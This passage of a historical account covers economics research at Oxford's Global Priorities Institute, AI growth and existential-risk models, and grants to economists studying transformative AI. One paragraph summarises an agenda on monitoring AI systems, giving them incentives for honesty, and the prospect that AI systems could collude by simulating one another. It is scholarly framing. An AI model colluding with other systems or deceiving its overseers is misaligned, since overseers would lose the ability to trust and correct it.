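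A summer programme gave a shorter introduction to students and recent PhDs in both disciplines. In 2019, its second year, 14 people spent up to eight weeks at the institute, each working with one of its researchers on a project often unrelated to their earlier work. They presented their results at a conference, and the best write-up won a prize. The institute cancelled the 2020 programme because of the pandemic and held a four-week version for 26 people in 2021. The programme later became the Oxford Global Priorities Fellowship. The institute covered travel and accommodation for the four weeks, and most fellows also received £5,000 from the Forethought Foundation for Global Priorities Research, a separate organisation in the same building.

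The institute also held 20 academic workshops. The early ones lasted two days, and participants could give talks as short as three minutes on ideas that were far from ready for an ordinary seminar. One was about the economics of catastrophe. The three workshops between December 2020 and June 2021 were held online and drew 61 economists and 118 philosophers from outside the institute. Although economists made up a third of these visitors, they gave 23 of the 48 outside presentations. The institute's questions therefore interested many economists it didn't employ, though attending an online workshop takes little commitment.

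Four senior economists visited remotely in the same academic year, and the institute reported that two of them were either working with its researchers or pursuing projects very close to its agenda.

The institute invited established economists to give its Atkinson Memorial Lectures, which commemorate the British economist Tony Atkinson. Yew-Kwang Ng of Nanyang Technological University in Singapore gave the first at the institute's launch, and Charles Jones of Stanford gave the lecture in the 2020–21 academic year. Jones had already co-written the NBER chapter on AI and growth, so the institute did not introduce him to the subject, but he became one of its affiliates.

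### Vivalt's plan for empirical work

The institute's second director, the economist Eva Vivalt, took leave from the University of Toronto to run it. In April 2023, she promised in *Current plans as the incoming director of the Global Priorities Institute* to develop its economics side. She wrote that the economists had worked mostly on theory until then. She also wanted careful empirical research, for instance on forecasting or on how to get decision-makers to use evidence. She expected to find people able to do it because many economists interested in global priorities came from applied fields such as development economics.

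Vivalt's earlier research had made her cautious about predicting what works. In the early 2010s she compiled estimates of the effects of popular aid programmes, including bed nets against malaria, deworming drugs and cash transfers. She had hoped to identify the best programme for each goal, but the results varied too much from place to place. She reasoned that if effects were that hard to predict in a heavily studied field, they would be even harder to predict where evidence was scarce. The economics of transformative AI is an extreme case of this problem, though her plan didn't make that connection. On AI, she said only that the existing teams were looking into whether they could contribute anything useful.

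Some of the empirical work was published. The institute's final list includes six papers by its staff on evidence and policy-making. Three are by Vivalt, alone or with co-authors, on how far study results generalise and how policymakers respond to them, but one of these came out in 2020, before she was director. Mattie Toma, a visitor from Warwick Business School, co-wrote two more, including one on making policymakers more sensitive to how much good a programme does. Only one paper, in which Susana Campos-Martins used stock prices to measure risk driven by AI, clearly connected the empirical turn to AI. The institute did move towards empirical work, but the shift depended on a few people, and most of the work had no bearing on AI.

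Vivalt also wanted a larger network of economists at other universities, and this became the main strategy. In November 2024 the Global Priorities Institute (2024) replaced its shared research agenda with separate ones for philosophy, economics and psychology. In replies below the announcement, Vivalt described economics and psychology at the institute as "stubs" and said that most of the work it supported took place elsewhere. That support was more ideas, meetings and discussion than money. She argued that academics are tied to their own universities, which prefer to hire people with different interests, and that even successful postdocs and predocs eventually leave for faculty jobs, so a successful field must do most of its work outside the centre that started it. She thought global priorities research had reached that stage.

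AI had a firmer place in the new plans. The Global Priorities Institute's *Economics Research Agenda* (2024) has nine topics, two of them about AI. Under the first, on the economics of AI, the agenda asks:

- How likely is it that tasks which resist automation would prevent explosive growth?
- How should governments regulate a technology whose dangers may become clear only as people use it?
- What would advanced AI do to inequality and political institutions, and how should those institutions govern companies or other private bodies that gain unprecedented power?

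The agenda's authors thought economists had already done important work on AI and labour markets but had studied these broader questions much less.

The second topic treats AI as a principal-agent problem, in which one party acts for another but may have different interests. Economists have studied such problems for decades, between managers and shareholders and between insurers and their customers. The agenda proposes using the same tools to design rules that give AI systems reason to tell the truth, and to decide how closely to monitor a system as people hand it more tasks. Another question is whether AI systems would collude more easily than people do, since they might be able to inspect or simulate one another and make commitments they can't break. The standard theory may need changes to fit AI. For example, economists usually assume that preferences stay fixed, but a "corrigible" system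 has no incentive to resist or deceive its operators even when they want to alter its preferences.

Some readers thought the agenda still underrated AI. Ozzie Gooen, commenting on the announcement, complained that the agenda's forecasting section concentrated on improving human judgement. He argued that improving the judgement of AI systems was more urgent and probably much easier. The institute closed eight months later, so it had little time to respond or to do much of the research it had outlined.

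### What the economists published

The Global Priorities Institute's closing page, *History of GPI*, lists the institute's publications by subject and marks which authors were staff and which were affiliates at other institutions. The economics section has 43 papers.

| Subject | Papers | With a staff author | With an affiliate but no staff author | By outsiders only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Normative economics, mainly welfare theory | 12 | 3 | 7 | 2 |
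| Evidence and policy-making | 9 | 6 | 1 | 2 |
| Population and welfare | 7 | 1 | 6 | 0 |
| Philanthropic decision-making | 6 | 1 | 4 | 1 |
| Risks and opportunities from AI | 5 | 3 | 2 | 0 |
| Existential and catastrophic risk | 4 | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| **Total** | **43** | **15** | **21** | **7** |

Nearly four-fifths of the papers are about welfare theory, evidence, population or giving. The welfare theorists asked, for instance, how much weight governments should give to the future and how to compare outcomes with different or infinite numbers of people. Several of the population papers are about the effects of a shrinking population. In his work on giving, Trammell studied donors who support the same cause but differ in patience, and found that the more patient donors may do best to invest all their money for a long time while the impatient ones spend.

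Only two of the five AI papers are about growth or human survival. One is a survey of growth under transformative AI by Trammell and Anton Korinek, and the other is Jones's paper on growth versus existential risk. The remaining three are Campos-Martins's study of stock prices, a theoretical paper on delegating tasks to AI, and an article on computational ethics in a cognitive science journal. *Existential Risk and Growth*, by Trammell and Leopold Aschenbrenner, is also about growth and survival, but the institute filed it under catastrophic risk. The closing page doesn't mark anyone who wrote these three growth and survival papers as staff, although Trammell, listed there as an affiliate, had started as a predoctoral fellow.

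The institute's philosophers wrote far more about AI than its economists did. The philosophy section of the list has 13 papers on AI risks and another nine on digital minds, which cover questions such as whether AI systems could be conscious and how people should treat them. It has about 100 papers in total, more than twice as many as the economics section.

Four of the 43 economics papers appeared in the most prestigious journals, *Econometrica*, the *American Economic Review* and the *Journal of Political Economy*. Affiliates also wrote three of these, and an outsider, Bård Harstad, wrote the fourth. This fits Vivalt's description of a field that had spread beyond Oxford, but it is weaker evidence that the institute caused the spread. People such as Jones and Millner had posts elsewhere and might have written the same papers without any contact with the institute, and the list includes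 work that staff had published before they joined.

### The closure

In late November 2024, a commenter asked how the institute could broaden its agenda when its budget seemed to be shrinking. Open Philanthropy had listed no new grant for a year, the summer fellowship hadn't taken place, and the commenter believed the institute had stopped hiring postdocs.

Vivalt replied on 1 December that "the funding environment is not as free as it was previously" and that this affected some decisions. But she called the commenter's account misleading. Open Philanthropy wasn't the only funder, she wrote, and a grant could pay for work many years after its date. She also denied that money was the reason for skipping the fellowship. The fellowship took a lot of researchers' time, she said, and the few best participants had contributed much more than the average one, so the institute expected a smaller,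 less frequent programme to provide most of the benefit. The commenter apologised and corrected the post.

In the same reply, Vivalt announced that she had resigned for personal reasons. She gave no sign that the institute was about to close. Adam Bales, a philosopher who had joined in 2021, became acting director.

The Global Priorities Institute closed at the end of July 2025, after seven years. Its closing page gives no reason. Open Philanthropy's four-year grant of June 2021 would have run out around then, and the last grant it lists is from October 2023, so the institute may have closed for lack of money. The loss of a director or a decision by the university could also explain it. Vivalt's comments, made eight months earlier, don't explain the closure, and neither does the closure of the Future of Humanity Institute, a separate Oxford centre that had shared the building.

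The institute expected interested researchers to continue many of its lines of research, and left its agendas online for them. Some of its philosophical activity continues elsewhere in Oxford. The Uehiro Oxford Institute's *UOI Annual Report 2026* (2026) includes the Parfit Memorial Lecture, the philosophers' counterpart to the Atkinson lectures. The Global Priorities Institute named no successor for its economics programme on its closing page.

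## The growth and risk models written in this circle, 2019 to 2024

Three papers on the Global Priorities Institute's final list deal with growth and human survival. Philip Trammell and Anton Korinek asked how AI could speed up growth and affect wages. Leopold Aschenbrenner, later joined by Trammell, asked whether faster growth makes extinction more likely. Charles Jones asked how much danger extra growth is worth. Open Philanthropy's staff were also working on growth at about the same time.

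### Machines that replace workers

Trammell and Korinek (2020), in *Economic growth under transformative AI*, reviewed the existing models and rewrote them in a common notation. They separated two things that AI might automate: the production of goods, and the research that improves technology. Their production function gives machines and workers separate technologies:

Y = [(A × K)^ρ + (B × L)^ρ]^(1/ρ)

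Here A is the productivity of machines and B is the productivity of workers. ρ is negative when machines and workers are poor substitutes (an elasticity below 1), positive when they are good substitutes, and 1 when they are perfect substitutes.

Most estimates put ρ below zero today, so labour is the bottleneck and lasting growth has to come from increases in B. AI that only made machines more productive would raise A, but labour would still be the bottleneck.

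If AI pushes ρ above zero, machines can drive growth on their own, and output ends up close to A × K. When society invests a share s of output in more machines, the economy grows at rate s × A. For example, if each machine produces 40% of its own value every year and society invests a quarter of output, growth is 10% a year without any new technology. If A also keeps rising, so does the growth rate, though output stays finite at every date. In both cases, labour's share of income falls towards zero.

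Wages are harder to predict, because workers would receive a shrinking share of a rapidly growing total. When ρ is between 0 and 1, machines complement workers a little, so wages grow quickly as machines become plentiful. With perfect substitution, adding machines does not change wages. Trammell and Korinek compare this to immigration by people with the same mix of skills as the existing population, which leaves wages unchanged once investment has caught up.

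Wages can also fall, because investors may move capital from equipment that helps workers to robots. If robots run one sector and people with equipment run another, wages keep rising only when workers' technology improves more than α/(1−α) times as fast as robots do, where α is the exponent on equipment in the second sector's production function. If α is one-third and robots improve by 10% a year, workers' technology has to improve by more than 5% a year.

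Natural resources are another threat to wages. Call them land (W), and let a be the combined exponent on machines and labour:

Y = A × F(K, L)^a × W^(1−a)

In this version technology (A) improves the whole economy, and the growth rate of output equals the growth rate of A divided by one minus capital's share of income. Before automation capital's share is about 33%, so technology growth of 1% a year supports output growth of about 1.5%. Land and other resources account for less than 5% of income, so full automation could raise capital's share to 95%. Technology growth of 1% a year would then support output growth of 20%.

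Growth in this case is very fast but steady. Wages stagnate even if technology improves people and machines equally, and if all progress goes into machines, wages fall once the elasticity of substitution exceeds 20. If land is harder to replace than in the equation, output reaches a ceiling and landowners receive nearly all income. Trammell and Korinek doubt that such a hard limit is close, because resources' share of income isn't rising and people use energy less than one five-thousandth as fast as sunlight delivers it to the Earth's surface.

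Individual tasks can be a bottleneck too. In the task model of Aghion and colleagues, automation has the same effect as an improvement in workers' own technology, because workers concentrate on the tasks that remain. This produces steady growth only if there is enough investment to equip every task machines can do. If automation advances faster than investment, or reaches the last task, people and machines compete directly and the economy behaves as it does under perfect substitution.

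The main cases in the 2023 version of the review by Trammell and Korinek are below. The first four assume that machines keep improving.

| What changes | Long-run growth | Labour's share of income | Wages |
|---|---|---|---|
| Machines improve but remain poor substitutes for workers | Unchanged | Rises towards 100% | Somewhat higher |
| Machines become good but imperfect substitutes | Accelerates | Falls towards zero | Accelerate |
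| Machines become perfect substitutes | Accelerates | Falls towards zero | Low and flat |
| Machines become perfect substitutes, with a moderate land limit | Faster but steady | Falls towards zero | Fall towards zero |
| Machines take over tasks one by one, and tasks are poor substitutes | Faster but steady | Settles above zero | Rise faster |

The most serious objection to the review is that all the dramatic rows depend on a change in substitutability that nobody has yet observed. Trammell and Korinek accept the evidence, and in their 2025 revision they report that updating Nordhaus's tests doesn't change his conclusions.

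They reply that full automation doesn't require better robots, because if a machine that can do all human work is possible at any price, rising wages will eventually make it worth building. They also argue that an explosion led by research would give little warning in economic statistics. The wage argument is persuasive about the distant future, but it gives no basis for estimating whether the change would take ten years or two hundred. The second argument isn't evidence for the theory, though it does make the theory harder to refute.

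Other economists point out that past automation created new tasks for people. Trammell and Korinek answer that humans have a finite set of abilities, so machines that match all of them could do the new tasks as well. People might keep some work because customers want a human, as in childcare, sport or religious services, but the theory can't predict how much anyone would pay for human work.

### Machines that do research

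In the research equation, a number λ describes how much extra effort helps:

growth rate of A = θ × A^(φ−1) × R^λ

R is research effort and θ is a constant. If λ is below 1, researchers partly duplicate one another's work. If φ (the effect of existing ideas on research) is below 1, technology's growth rate settles at λ/(1−φ) times that of research effort. The economist Nicholas Bloom and colleagues estimated this ratio at about one-third, so research effort must grow 3% a year for technology to improve 1% a year.

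If machines take over research but production still needs people, the number of machines grows in line with technology, so a 1% improvement in technology leads to 1% more research effort. That effort improves technology by another third of 1%, then a ninth, and so on, with each gain a third of the last. Growth explodes only if this ratio is above 1. At one-third, automating research is hardly transformative, since it raises technology's long-run growth rate from a third of the population growth rate to half of it.

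The ratio may be higher for AI. A single large system may waste less effort than many separate people. Developers could also copy their best AI researcher, whereas the average ability of human researchers has fallen as the profession has grown. An estimate that allows for this decline puts the ratio at about three-fifths. For computer chips it may be about 5, and for the efficiency of AI software it appears to be above 1.

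Other bottlenecks might still slow research. Some experiments have to happen one after another, and some knowledge comes only from real economic activity, which more computing can't replace. Trammell and Korinek therefore became more cautious. In 2023 they concluded that sufficiently advanced AI would probably speed growth through both production and research, but in 2025 they wrote that automating research alone might not transform growth.

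Even so, it could cause a temporary burst. They estimate that if the software were as capable and efficient as a human brain, the stock of Nvidia chips in early 2026 could run about 10 million AI researchers, which is about as many researchers as the world already has.

If machines do some of the work in both production and research, each speeds up the other. With an elasticity of exactly 1, Aghion and colleagues' condition applies, and a half-automated economy can explode if φ is one half. But with λ at 1, Bloom and colleagues' estimate implies a φ of about −2. If machines did half of all research tasks, they would then also need to do more than five-sixths of production for growth to explode. Once machines can replace workers in all production and also contribute to research, growth explodes for any value of φ, at least until natural resources become a tighter limit.

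### Open Philanthropy's own growth reports

Trammell and Korinek declined to say how likely any of these outcomes was, but Open Philanthropy wanted to know the odds. In *Could Advanced AI Drive Explosive Economic Growth?*, Davidson (2021) assessed how likely world output was to grow by more than 30% a year at some point before 2100. At that rate the economy doubles every two to three years, instead of every 20 to 30.

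Davidson built on a 2020 report on very long-run growth by David Roodman, a colleague at Open Philanthropy. Trammell and Korinek used Roodman's data to show that growth in world output per person has sped up over the past five centuries. Growth of 2% or 3% a year, which looks normal over the past 150 years, looks unusual over the past 10,000.

Davidson explained both patterns with one theory. For most of history, more output supported more people, who had more ideas, which raised output again. This loop broke when people in richer societies began to have fewer children, so extra output no longer led to extra workers. AI could restore it because a growing economy can build more machines to do the work, so capital takes the place of population in the equations.

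Benjamin Jones, who had co-written the chapter on AI and growth with Aghion and Charles Jones, reviewed Davidson's report. He called it thought-provoking and balanced, then discussed his comments with Davidson. The donor evidently wanted its staff's reasoning to withstand criticism from growth economists, but its interest was narrower than theirs. Davidson mainly asked how fast the economy might grow, whereas much of Trammell and Korinek's review is about who would receive the income.

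### Does faster growth make extinction more likely?

In the summer of 2019, Aschenbrenner was a research fellow at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, where he worked on the link between growth and existential risk. His paper *Existential Risk and Growth* (2019) models an economy that produces consumption goods and safety goods, such as more reliable locks on nuclear weapons. The model covers all human-made dangers, of which AI is one example.

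Its central equation gives the hazard rate, roughly the chance of an existential catastrophe in a year:

hazard = k × C^ε × H^(−β)

C is total consumption, H is total safety output and k is a constant. Consumption raises the hazard and safety output lowers it. If X is the hazard added up over all future years, humanity's chance of avoiding catastrophe is e^(−X).

Small risks therefore matter if they persist. A hazard of 0.1% a year that never falls adds up to infinity, so catastrophe is certain sooner or later. If the hazard starts at 0.1% and halves every century, the total, X, is only 0.14 and the chance of survival is 87%. Humanity has a long future only if the hazard eventually falls towards zero fast enough.

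Growth makes the world more dangerous when ε is larger than β and the share of resources spent on safety stays fixed. Aschenbrenner set ε at 0.4 and β at 0.3 in his simulation, so doubling both consumption and safety raises the hazard by 7%. He thought ε was probably larger because human-made risks seem to have grown over the past century despite greater efforts to reduce them, but he found no good data on safety spending.

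What can save this world is that richer people choose more safety. Aschenbrenner used a standard utility function, a formula for how much people value consumption:

u(c) = ū + c^(1−γ)/(1−γ)

The curvature parameter γ measures how quickly extra consumption loses its value, and ū is a constant that helps set the value of being alive. When γ is above 1, a rich person gains little from consuming more but would lose a great deal by dying. Suppose γ is 1.5 and people value a year of life at four times their annual consumption. Once their consumption quadruples, they value a year of life at ten times the new amount. They therefore move workers and scientists into safety work, even if they care little about the distant future.

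In the simulation, the hazard is about 0.1% a year today, rises for centuries and then falls. Aschenbrenner called this an existential risk Kuznets curve, after the pattern in which pollution rises and then falls as countries grow richer. The simulated chance of surviving from today onwards is 19.3%.

He then sped up growth by raising population growth from 1% to 2% a year for 30 years, since more people produce more ideas in this model. The hazard rises faster at first, but people sooner become rich enough to want safety, and the chance of long-run survival increases to 20.8%. Anyone measuring the hazard along the way, even hundreds of years later, would wrongly conclude that the faster growth had made humanity less safe. A temporary boom that leaves nobody permanently richer, however, lowers the chance of survival by 0.17 percentage points.

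The result fails under some plausible assumptions. If γ is 1 or less and ε exceeds β, people never shift to safety quickly enough and catastrophe is certain. Catastrophe is also certain if (ε − β)/β exceeds a measure of research productivity, which other economists had put between 0.5 and 2. With Aschenbrenner's values the ratio is one-third, not far below that range, and he called the case in which catastrophe is certain "surprisingly possible". The survival figures are also illustrative, since he chose the starting hazard to match a common benchmark.

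### How the argument changed

The Global Priorities Institute issued Aschenbrenner's paper in its working paper series in 2020. By 2024 Trammell had become a co-author, and they had rebuilt the argument. *Existential Risk and Growth* (Trammell and Aschenbrenner, 2024) begins without any economics. They assumed that each level of technology carries its own hazard and that progress passes through every level once, so faster progress means less time at each dangerous level.

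Suppose humanity takes 50 years to develop through a range of technologies that carries an extinction hazard of 0.2% a year. The cumulative hazard, X, is then 0.1, and the chance of survival is 90%. At twice the speed, the same progress takes 25 years and the chance rises to 95%. If the hazard never fades, humanity eventually dies out at any speed. In this simple case, faster progress therefore either helps or makes no difference. Stopping within the range leads to eventual extinction because the hazard stays above zero forever.

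But why should later technologies be safer? The philosopher David Thorstad had complained that people usually asserted this "time of perils" idea without a strong defence, and had criticised an earlier draft of the paper. Trammell and Aschenbrenner answered with a second model, in which technology always raises the hazard unless policy responds:

consumption = A × x

hazard = k × A^a × x^b

Technology (A) sets the most that people could consume, and society chooses the fraction x that it actually consumes. A lower x could mean banning a dangerous production process or paying for pandemic detection. Because the exponent b is larger than a, society can become safer and richer at once. For example, if a is 1 and b is 2, quadrupling technology quadruples the hazard. Halving x cancels that increase, and people still consume twice as much as before.

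As people grow richer they choose to go further than this, and the hazard falls. If utility is curved enough, the hazard falls quickly enough to give humanity a chance of surviving indefinitely. Expected growth also helps, because people have more reason to protect a future they expect to be good. Trammell and Aschenbrenner say this model withstands Thorstad's criticism.

They also added an exception for cases where the danger comes from the speed of change, not from the technologies that already exist. If each new experiment carries a fixed risk, faster progress brings the same risks forward without changing the total, while stopping avoids them. If rushing makes each step more dangerous, acceleration can increase the total risk. For instance, if the yearly hazard rises with the square of the speed, doubling the speed quadruples the yearly hazard but halves the time people are exposed to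 it, so the total risk doubles.

By December 2025 the question had changed again. In another version of *Existential Risk and Growth*, Trammell and Aschenbrenner (2025) looked for the growth rate that minimises total risk, and found that it is typically positive and could easily be high. Below that rate, faster progress gives people both more consumption and more safety. Over six years, the argument had developed from a claim about one simulated economy into a more general one with clearer exceptions. It was still a working paper, and *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, an October 2026 paper on how to pace AI, cites a further version from January 2026.

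Coordination is the weak point in these models. Safety benefits everyone, so each country or company has a reason to let others pay for it. A commenter on the first draft of *Existential Risk and Economic Growth* argued that fear of falling behind a rival can drive spending on war and dangerous technology however rich people are. *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025) also mentions that a lack of coordination could prevent the shift to safety.

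Aschenbrenner acknowledged in 2019 that real governments were unlikely to choose the best level of safety, but argued that his model showed what good institutions would aim for when the public is impatient, which might roughly indicate what societies do over very long periods. The 2024 version concedes more directly that acceleration can increase risk when policy fails badly enough. This is a large concession for AI, where competition between companies and between countries is one of the main worries.

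The result also concerns the overall pace of technological progress. Society may be able to speed up vaccines while delaying dangerous biotechnology, and Trammell and Aschenbrenner agree that this could do more good than changing the pace of all technology. *The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* (2023) draws a more cautious lesson from similar growth models, which is that if richer societies come to prefer safety to growth, safety may already deserve more attention than acceleration.

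### How much danger is growth worth?

In *The A.I. Dilemma*, Charles Jones (2023) treated AI as a trade-off between higher income and danger. According to SIEPR, the Stanford economic policy institute where he is a senior fellow, he began with rough calculations out of curiosity and was surprised by the answer. He presented the work in a May 2023 lecture for Markus' Academy (2023), an online series based at Princeton, and published it in *American Economic Review: Insights* in December 2024.

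In the simple model, society chooses how many years (T) to use AI. Consumption grows at a rate g during that time, and each year carries an extinction risk of δ. Society then stops using AI, keeps its higher income and faces no further danger. It chooses T to maximise:

expected utility = e^(−δT) × u(c₀ × e^(gT))

The best time to stop using AI is when a year of life is worth g/δ times a year's consumption, where g is the annual growth rate and δ is the annual risk of extinction. If growth is 10% and the risk is 1%, that ratio is 10. Suppose a year of life is worth six times annual consumption today. With logarithmic utility (γ = 1), this multiple rises by 0.1 with each year of 10% growth, so it reaches 10 after 40 years, when society should stop using AI. By then consumption is about 55 times higher, and there is a 67% chance that humanity has survived.

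Whether a one-in-three chance of extinction is acceptable depends heavily on the curvature of utility, γ. The table compares two values of γ under the same growth and risk.

| Years using AI | Consumption relative to today | Chance of survival | Expected utility, γ = 1 | Expected utility, γ = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 100% | 6.00 | 6.00 |
| 5 | 1.6 | 95% | 6.18 | 6.08 |
| 20 | 7.4 | 82% | 6.55 | 5.62 |
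| 40 | 55 | 67% | 6.70 | 4.68 |
| 60 | 403 | 55% | 6.59 | 3.84 |

With γ at 2, the best choice is to stop using AI after about four and a half years, when consumption is 57% higher and the chance of survival is still 96%. Utility starts at 6 and can never exceed 7, so continuing would add little. If the risk is 2% a year, the ratio of growth to risk falls to 5, below today's value of life, and society shouldn't use AI at all under either value of γ.

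Longer lives change the answer because they add years, not just more consumption in each year. Jones's richer model takes this into account. In a simplified version, society faces a single gamble. Without AI, consumption grows by 2% a year. With AI, there is some immediate chance of extinction, and consumption grows by 10% a year if humanity survives. People discount the future by 1% a year and have a 1% yearly chance of dying, which AI might halve. The highest extinction risk worth accepting would then be:

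| Curvature of utility | AI only speeds up growth | AI also halves the death rate |
|---|---|---|
| γ = 1 | 36% | 59% |
| γ = 2 | 5% | 29% |
| γ = 3 | 2% | 27% |

People with γ at 2 or 3 would accept very little risk of human extinction in exchange for higher consumption, but they would accept a risk of more than 25% if it doubled average lifespans. The risk they would accept therefore depends heavily on whether advanced AI would bring large medical advances. This calculation weighs the interests of people alive now, and someone who also counted future generations would see more at stake in extinction.

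The most damaging criticism of this approach is in Trammell and Aschenbrenner's 2025 paper. They object to models in which halting technological progress removes all risk, as in Jones's simple version, where the danger ends once society stops using AI. If other dangerous technologies already exist, halting progress could leave humanity exposed to them for longer.

This criticism applies only if AI would change other risks, for instance by helping scientists develop vaccines or by making weapons easier to build. A constant danger that AI doesn't affect, such as an unchanging risk of nuclear war, reduces the value of every choice of T by the same proportion, so the best stopping date stays the same. Jones's model also leaves out spending on safety, which he addressed in a later paper.

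The choice between using AI and stopping also leaves out the option of pausing and continuing later. The economist Tom Houlden explored this option in an extension of *The AI Dilemma* for effective altruists. In August 2025 he corrected an error in the code for his results on pausing. With the corrected code, a pause was the best choice in some of the cases he had considered.

### The authors' ties to the donors

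These six authors had quite different relationships with the AI risk donors.

| Author | Tie to the donors |
|---|---|
| David Roodman | Employee of Open Philanthropy |
| Tom Davidson | Employee of Open Philanthropy |
| Philip Trammell | Predoctoral fellow and later an affiliate of the Global Priorities Institute, which Open Philanthropy funded; Open Philanthropy also supported the 2024 risk paper |
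| Leopold Aschenbrenner | Affiliate of the Global Priorities Institute; Open Philanthropy supported the 2024 risk paper |
| Anton Korinek | Grantee of the Long-Term Future Fund by May 2021, for an online course |
| Charles Jones | Affiliate of the Global Priorities Institute; no grant found |

*Existential Risk and Growth* has the clearest financial link of the three academic papers. In the 2024 version, Trammell and Aschenbrenner acknowledge support from Open Philanthropy, the Future of Humanity Institute and the Centre for Effective Altruism, a charity that supports the effective altruism movement. In 2019, Aschenbrenner thanked only the institute and the charity. The size of Open Philanthropy's support is unknown.

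The funding didn't guarantee a conclusion that suited AI risk donors. Trammell and Aschenbrenner's 2024 paper concludes that concern for survival should usually favour speeding technology up. It cites the Future of Life Institute's 2023 call for a pause in AI development as an example of the view that such concern should slow technology down. The paper's argument doesn't rule out a pause for AI alone, but it offers little support for one.

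The growth review's funding is harder to trace. The 2023 and 2025 versions mention Stanford's Digital Economy Lab, the Brookings Institution and the University of Virginia's Darden School of Business, but no AI risk donor. Open Philanthropy's general support for the Global Priorities Institute may still have paid for some of Trammell's time. Korinek had a university post, and the known grant from the Long-Term Future Fund was for teaching.

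Jones wrote "Nothing to disclose" on his working paper, but he knew people whom the donors had supported. He thanked Davidson, Korinek, Trammell and Charlotte Siegmann, a former predoctoral fellow at the Global Priorities Institute, for comments. He also listed Oxford among the places where he had presented the paper.

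## Grants to economists at Virginia and Stanford, 2021 to 2025

Anton Korinek was already an established economist when an AI risk donor first funded his work. He wrote his doctoral thesis at Columbia under Joseph Stiglitz, on emerging economies that borrow in dollars, and then studied financial crises for about a decade. Much of that research was about externalities, the costs that one person's choices impose on others. A bank or country that borrows heavily makes a crisis more likely for others too, so governments may have reason to tax the borrowing.

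### From financial crises to AI

Korinek taught himself programming and studied neural networks as a teenager in Austria. He told Sablik (2025) in *Anton Korinek*, a Federal Reserve Bank of Richmond interview, that progress in the early 2010s made him wonder whether artificial networks would eventually do everything a brain can do. The question became personal when his first child was born in 2015, because he thought AI would almost certainly become very powerful within his daughter's lifetime, and possibly within his own.

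Korinek shifted gradually from studying international capital flows to studying AI. His CV (Korinek, 2025) lists articles on capital flows as late as 2022, but he was teaching undergraduates about AI and automation by 2018, the year he moved to the University of Virginia. He also organised conferences on the macroeconomics of AI in 2018 and 2020 with the International Monetary Fund and the Institute for New Economic Thinking, a general funder of economic research. He names no AI risk donor among his funders before 2021, so the donors didn't bring him into the subject.

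From 2021 to 2024, Korinek also led work on economics at the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), a research group that grew out of Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute. He had helped run GovAI's webinars since 2020. The post led him to work more on policy. He organised a conference on governing transformative AI with the Brookings Institution, a Washington think tank, in 2022, and in 2023 he co-wrote GovAI papers on regulating the most capable AI models and on the risks of releasing them openly. It isn't clear whether GovAI paid him a salary.

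### A course for economists

The Long-Term Future Fund gave Korinek $71,500 in April 2021 for a free online course. He had already made a trial version for his own graduate students. The grant was to pay for his time, a student assistant, video editing, guest lecturers, copyright fees and support from the university.

Asya Bergal, the fund's chair, mainly hoped to recruit economics students to longtermist work. She wrote in the EA Funds report that economists such as Robin Hanson and Philip Trammell had already greatly influenced longtermist thinking. She had read much of Korinek and Trammell's growth review and thought it was a good summary. She also expected the course to be a useful reference, because she knew of no better collection of material on the subject.

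Korinek aimed for 50 students to finish the course in autumn 2021. Bergal thought 50 was probably too few to include anyone who became really excited about the material. She supported the grant because he could repeat and improve the course, so the money could still be well spent even if the first year went poorly.

Korinek announced the course on the Effective Altruism Forum around December 2021. This was an odd place to look for economists new to longtermist ideas, since most of the forum's readers already knew them. But the course was open to anyone, and most of its later students probably found it elsewhere.

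Korinek, in *The Economics of AI*, spreads 96 videos over six modules:

1. The nature of intelligence, agents and information.
2. Models of technological progress, including progress that saves labour.
3. Growth, from subsistence economies to a possible singularity.
4. Labour markets and inequality.
5. Policy, including competition law, a universal basic income and ways to steer technology.
6. Economies in which humans aren't the only intelligent agents, and the problem of keeping control of AI.

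Only the last module and part of the third are about the long-term questions that interested Bergal most. She had noticed this in the trial version but still supported the course.

Korinek's course page showed 13,180 enrolments in September 2025 and 18,410 in May 2026. More than a quarter of all students had joined in those eight months, over four years after the course began. The grant comes to less than $4 per student.

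However, enrolling takes a few clicks, and many people who start free online courses never finish them. If 0.3% of those 18,410 people completed this one, the total would exceed 50, but Korinek's target was for the first run, and no completion figures are available for any run. There is also no count of students who went on to do research on transformative AI, the outcome Bergal most wanted. The course clearly reached many more people than she expected, but it is still unknown whether it recruited any economists.

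### Korinek's other funders

The Future of Life Institute's *University of Virginia* (2025) records a second grant, of $109,564, for Korinek's research on the economics of transformative AI. The entry, published in February 2025, gives no reasons for the grant and describes no results. In June 2025 Korinek listed several projects under way, including studies of taxation in the age of AI and of how economists can use AI agents, but the grant can't be matched to any of them.

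The two grants total $181,064 over about four years. Korinek was a tenured professor during that time and also had funding from several other sources.

| Funder | Years | Kind of funder |
|---|---|---|
| Institute for New Economic Thinking | 2018–22 | Economic research |
| Batten Institute and Bankard Fund | 2020–22 and 2024–25 | Within the University of Virginia |
| Hewlett Foundation | 2021–23 | General foundation |
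| Brookings Institution | 2021–23 | Think tank |
| Long-Term Future Fund | 2021–22 | AI risk donor |
| Longview Philanthropy | 2022–23 | Adviser to donors, with aims close to those of the AI risk donors |
| Future of Life Institute | 2025 | AI risk donor |

The size of the Longview grant is unknown, and Korinek's CV doesn't list amounts for the others, so the AI risk donors' share of his research money is unknown too. He had begun this work before they supported him and had other funders while they did, so he would probably have continued if they had stopped funding him, though perhaps with less time for the subject.

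His standing among economists rose quickly in these years. In November 2023 he gave evidence to a United States Senate forum on AI, and in December his guide to using language models in economic research was the lead article in the *Journal of Economic Literature*. He also chaired the thesis committee of Donghyun Suh, who finished a doctorate in 2024 and co-wrote a paper with him on the transition to AGI. The release of ChatGPT in November 2022 probably did more than any grant to widen the audience for this work, because it made almost everyone more interested in AI.

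### The Asilomar workshop

In November 2023 Open Philanthropy recommended a gift of $120,000 to Stanford for a workshop on the economic and societal effects of transformative AI. One of the organisers was the Stanford Digital Economy Lab, led by Erik Brynjolfsson, an economist known for his research on how computers affect productivity. Open Philanthropy doesn't name the venue, but judging by the subject, organisers and timing, the gift very probably paid for a meeting in March 2024 at Asilomar, a conference centre on the Californian coast. Korinek lists a workshop there that year on the economics of transformative AI, and Brynjolfsson's lab later supported the paper that came out of it.

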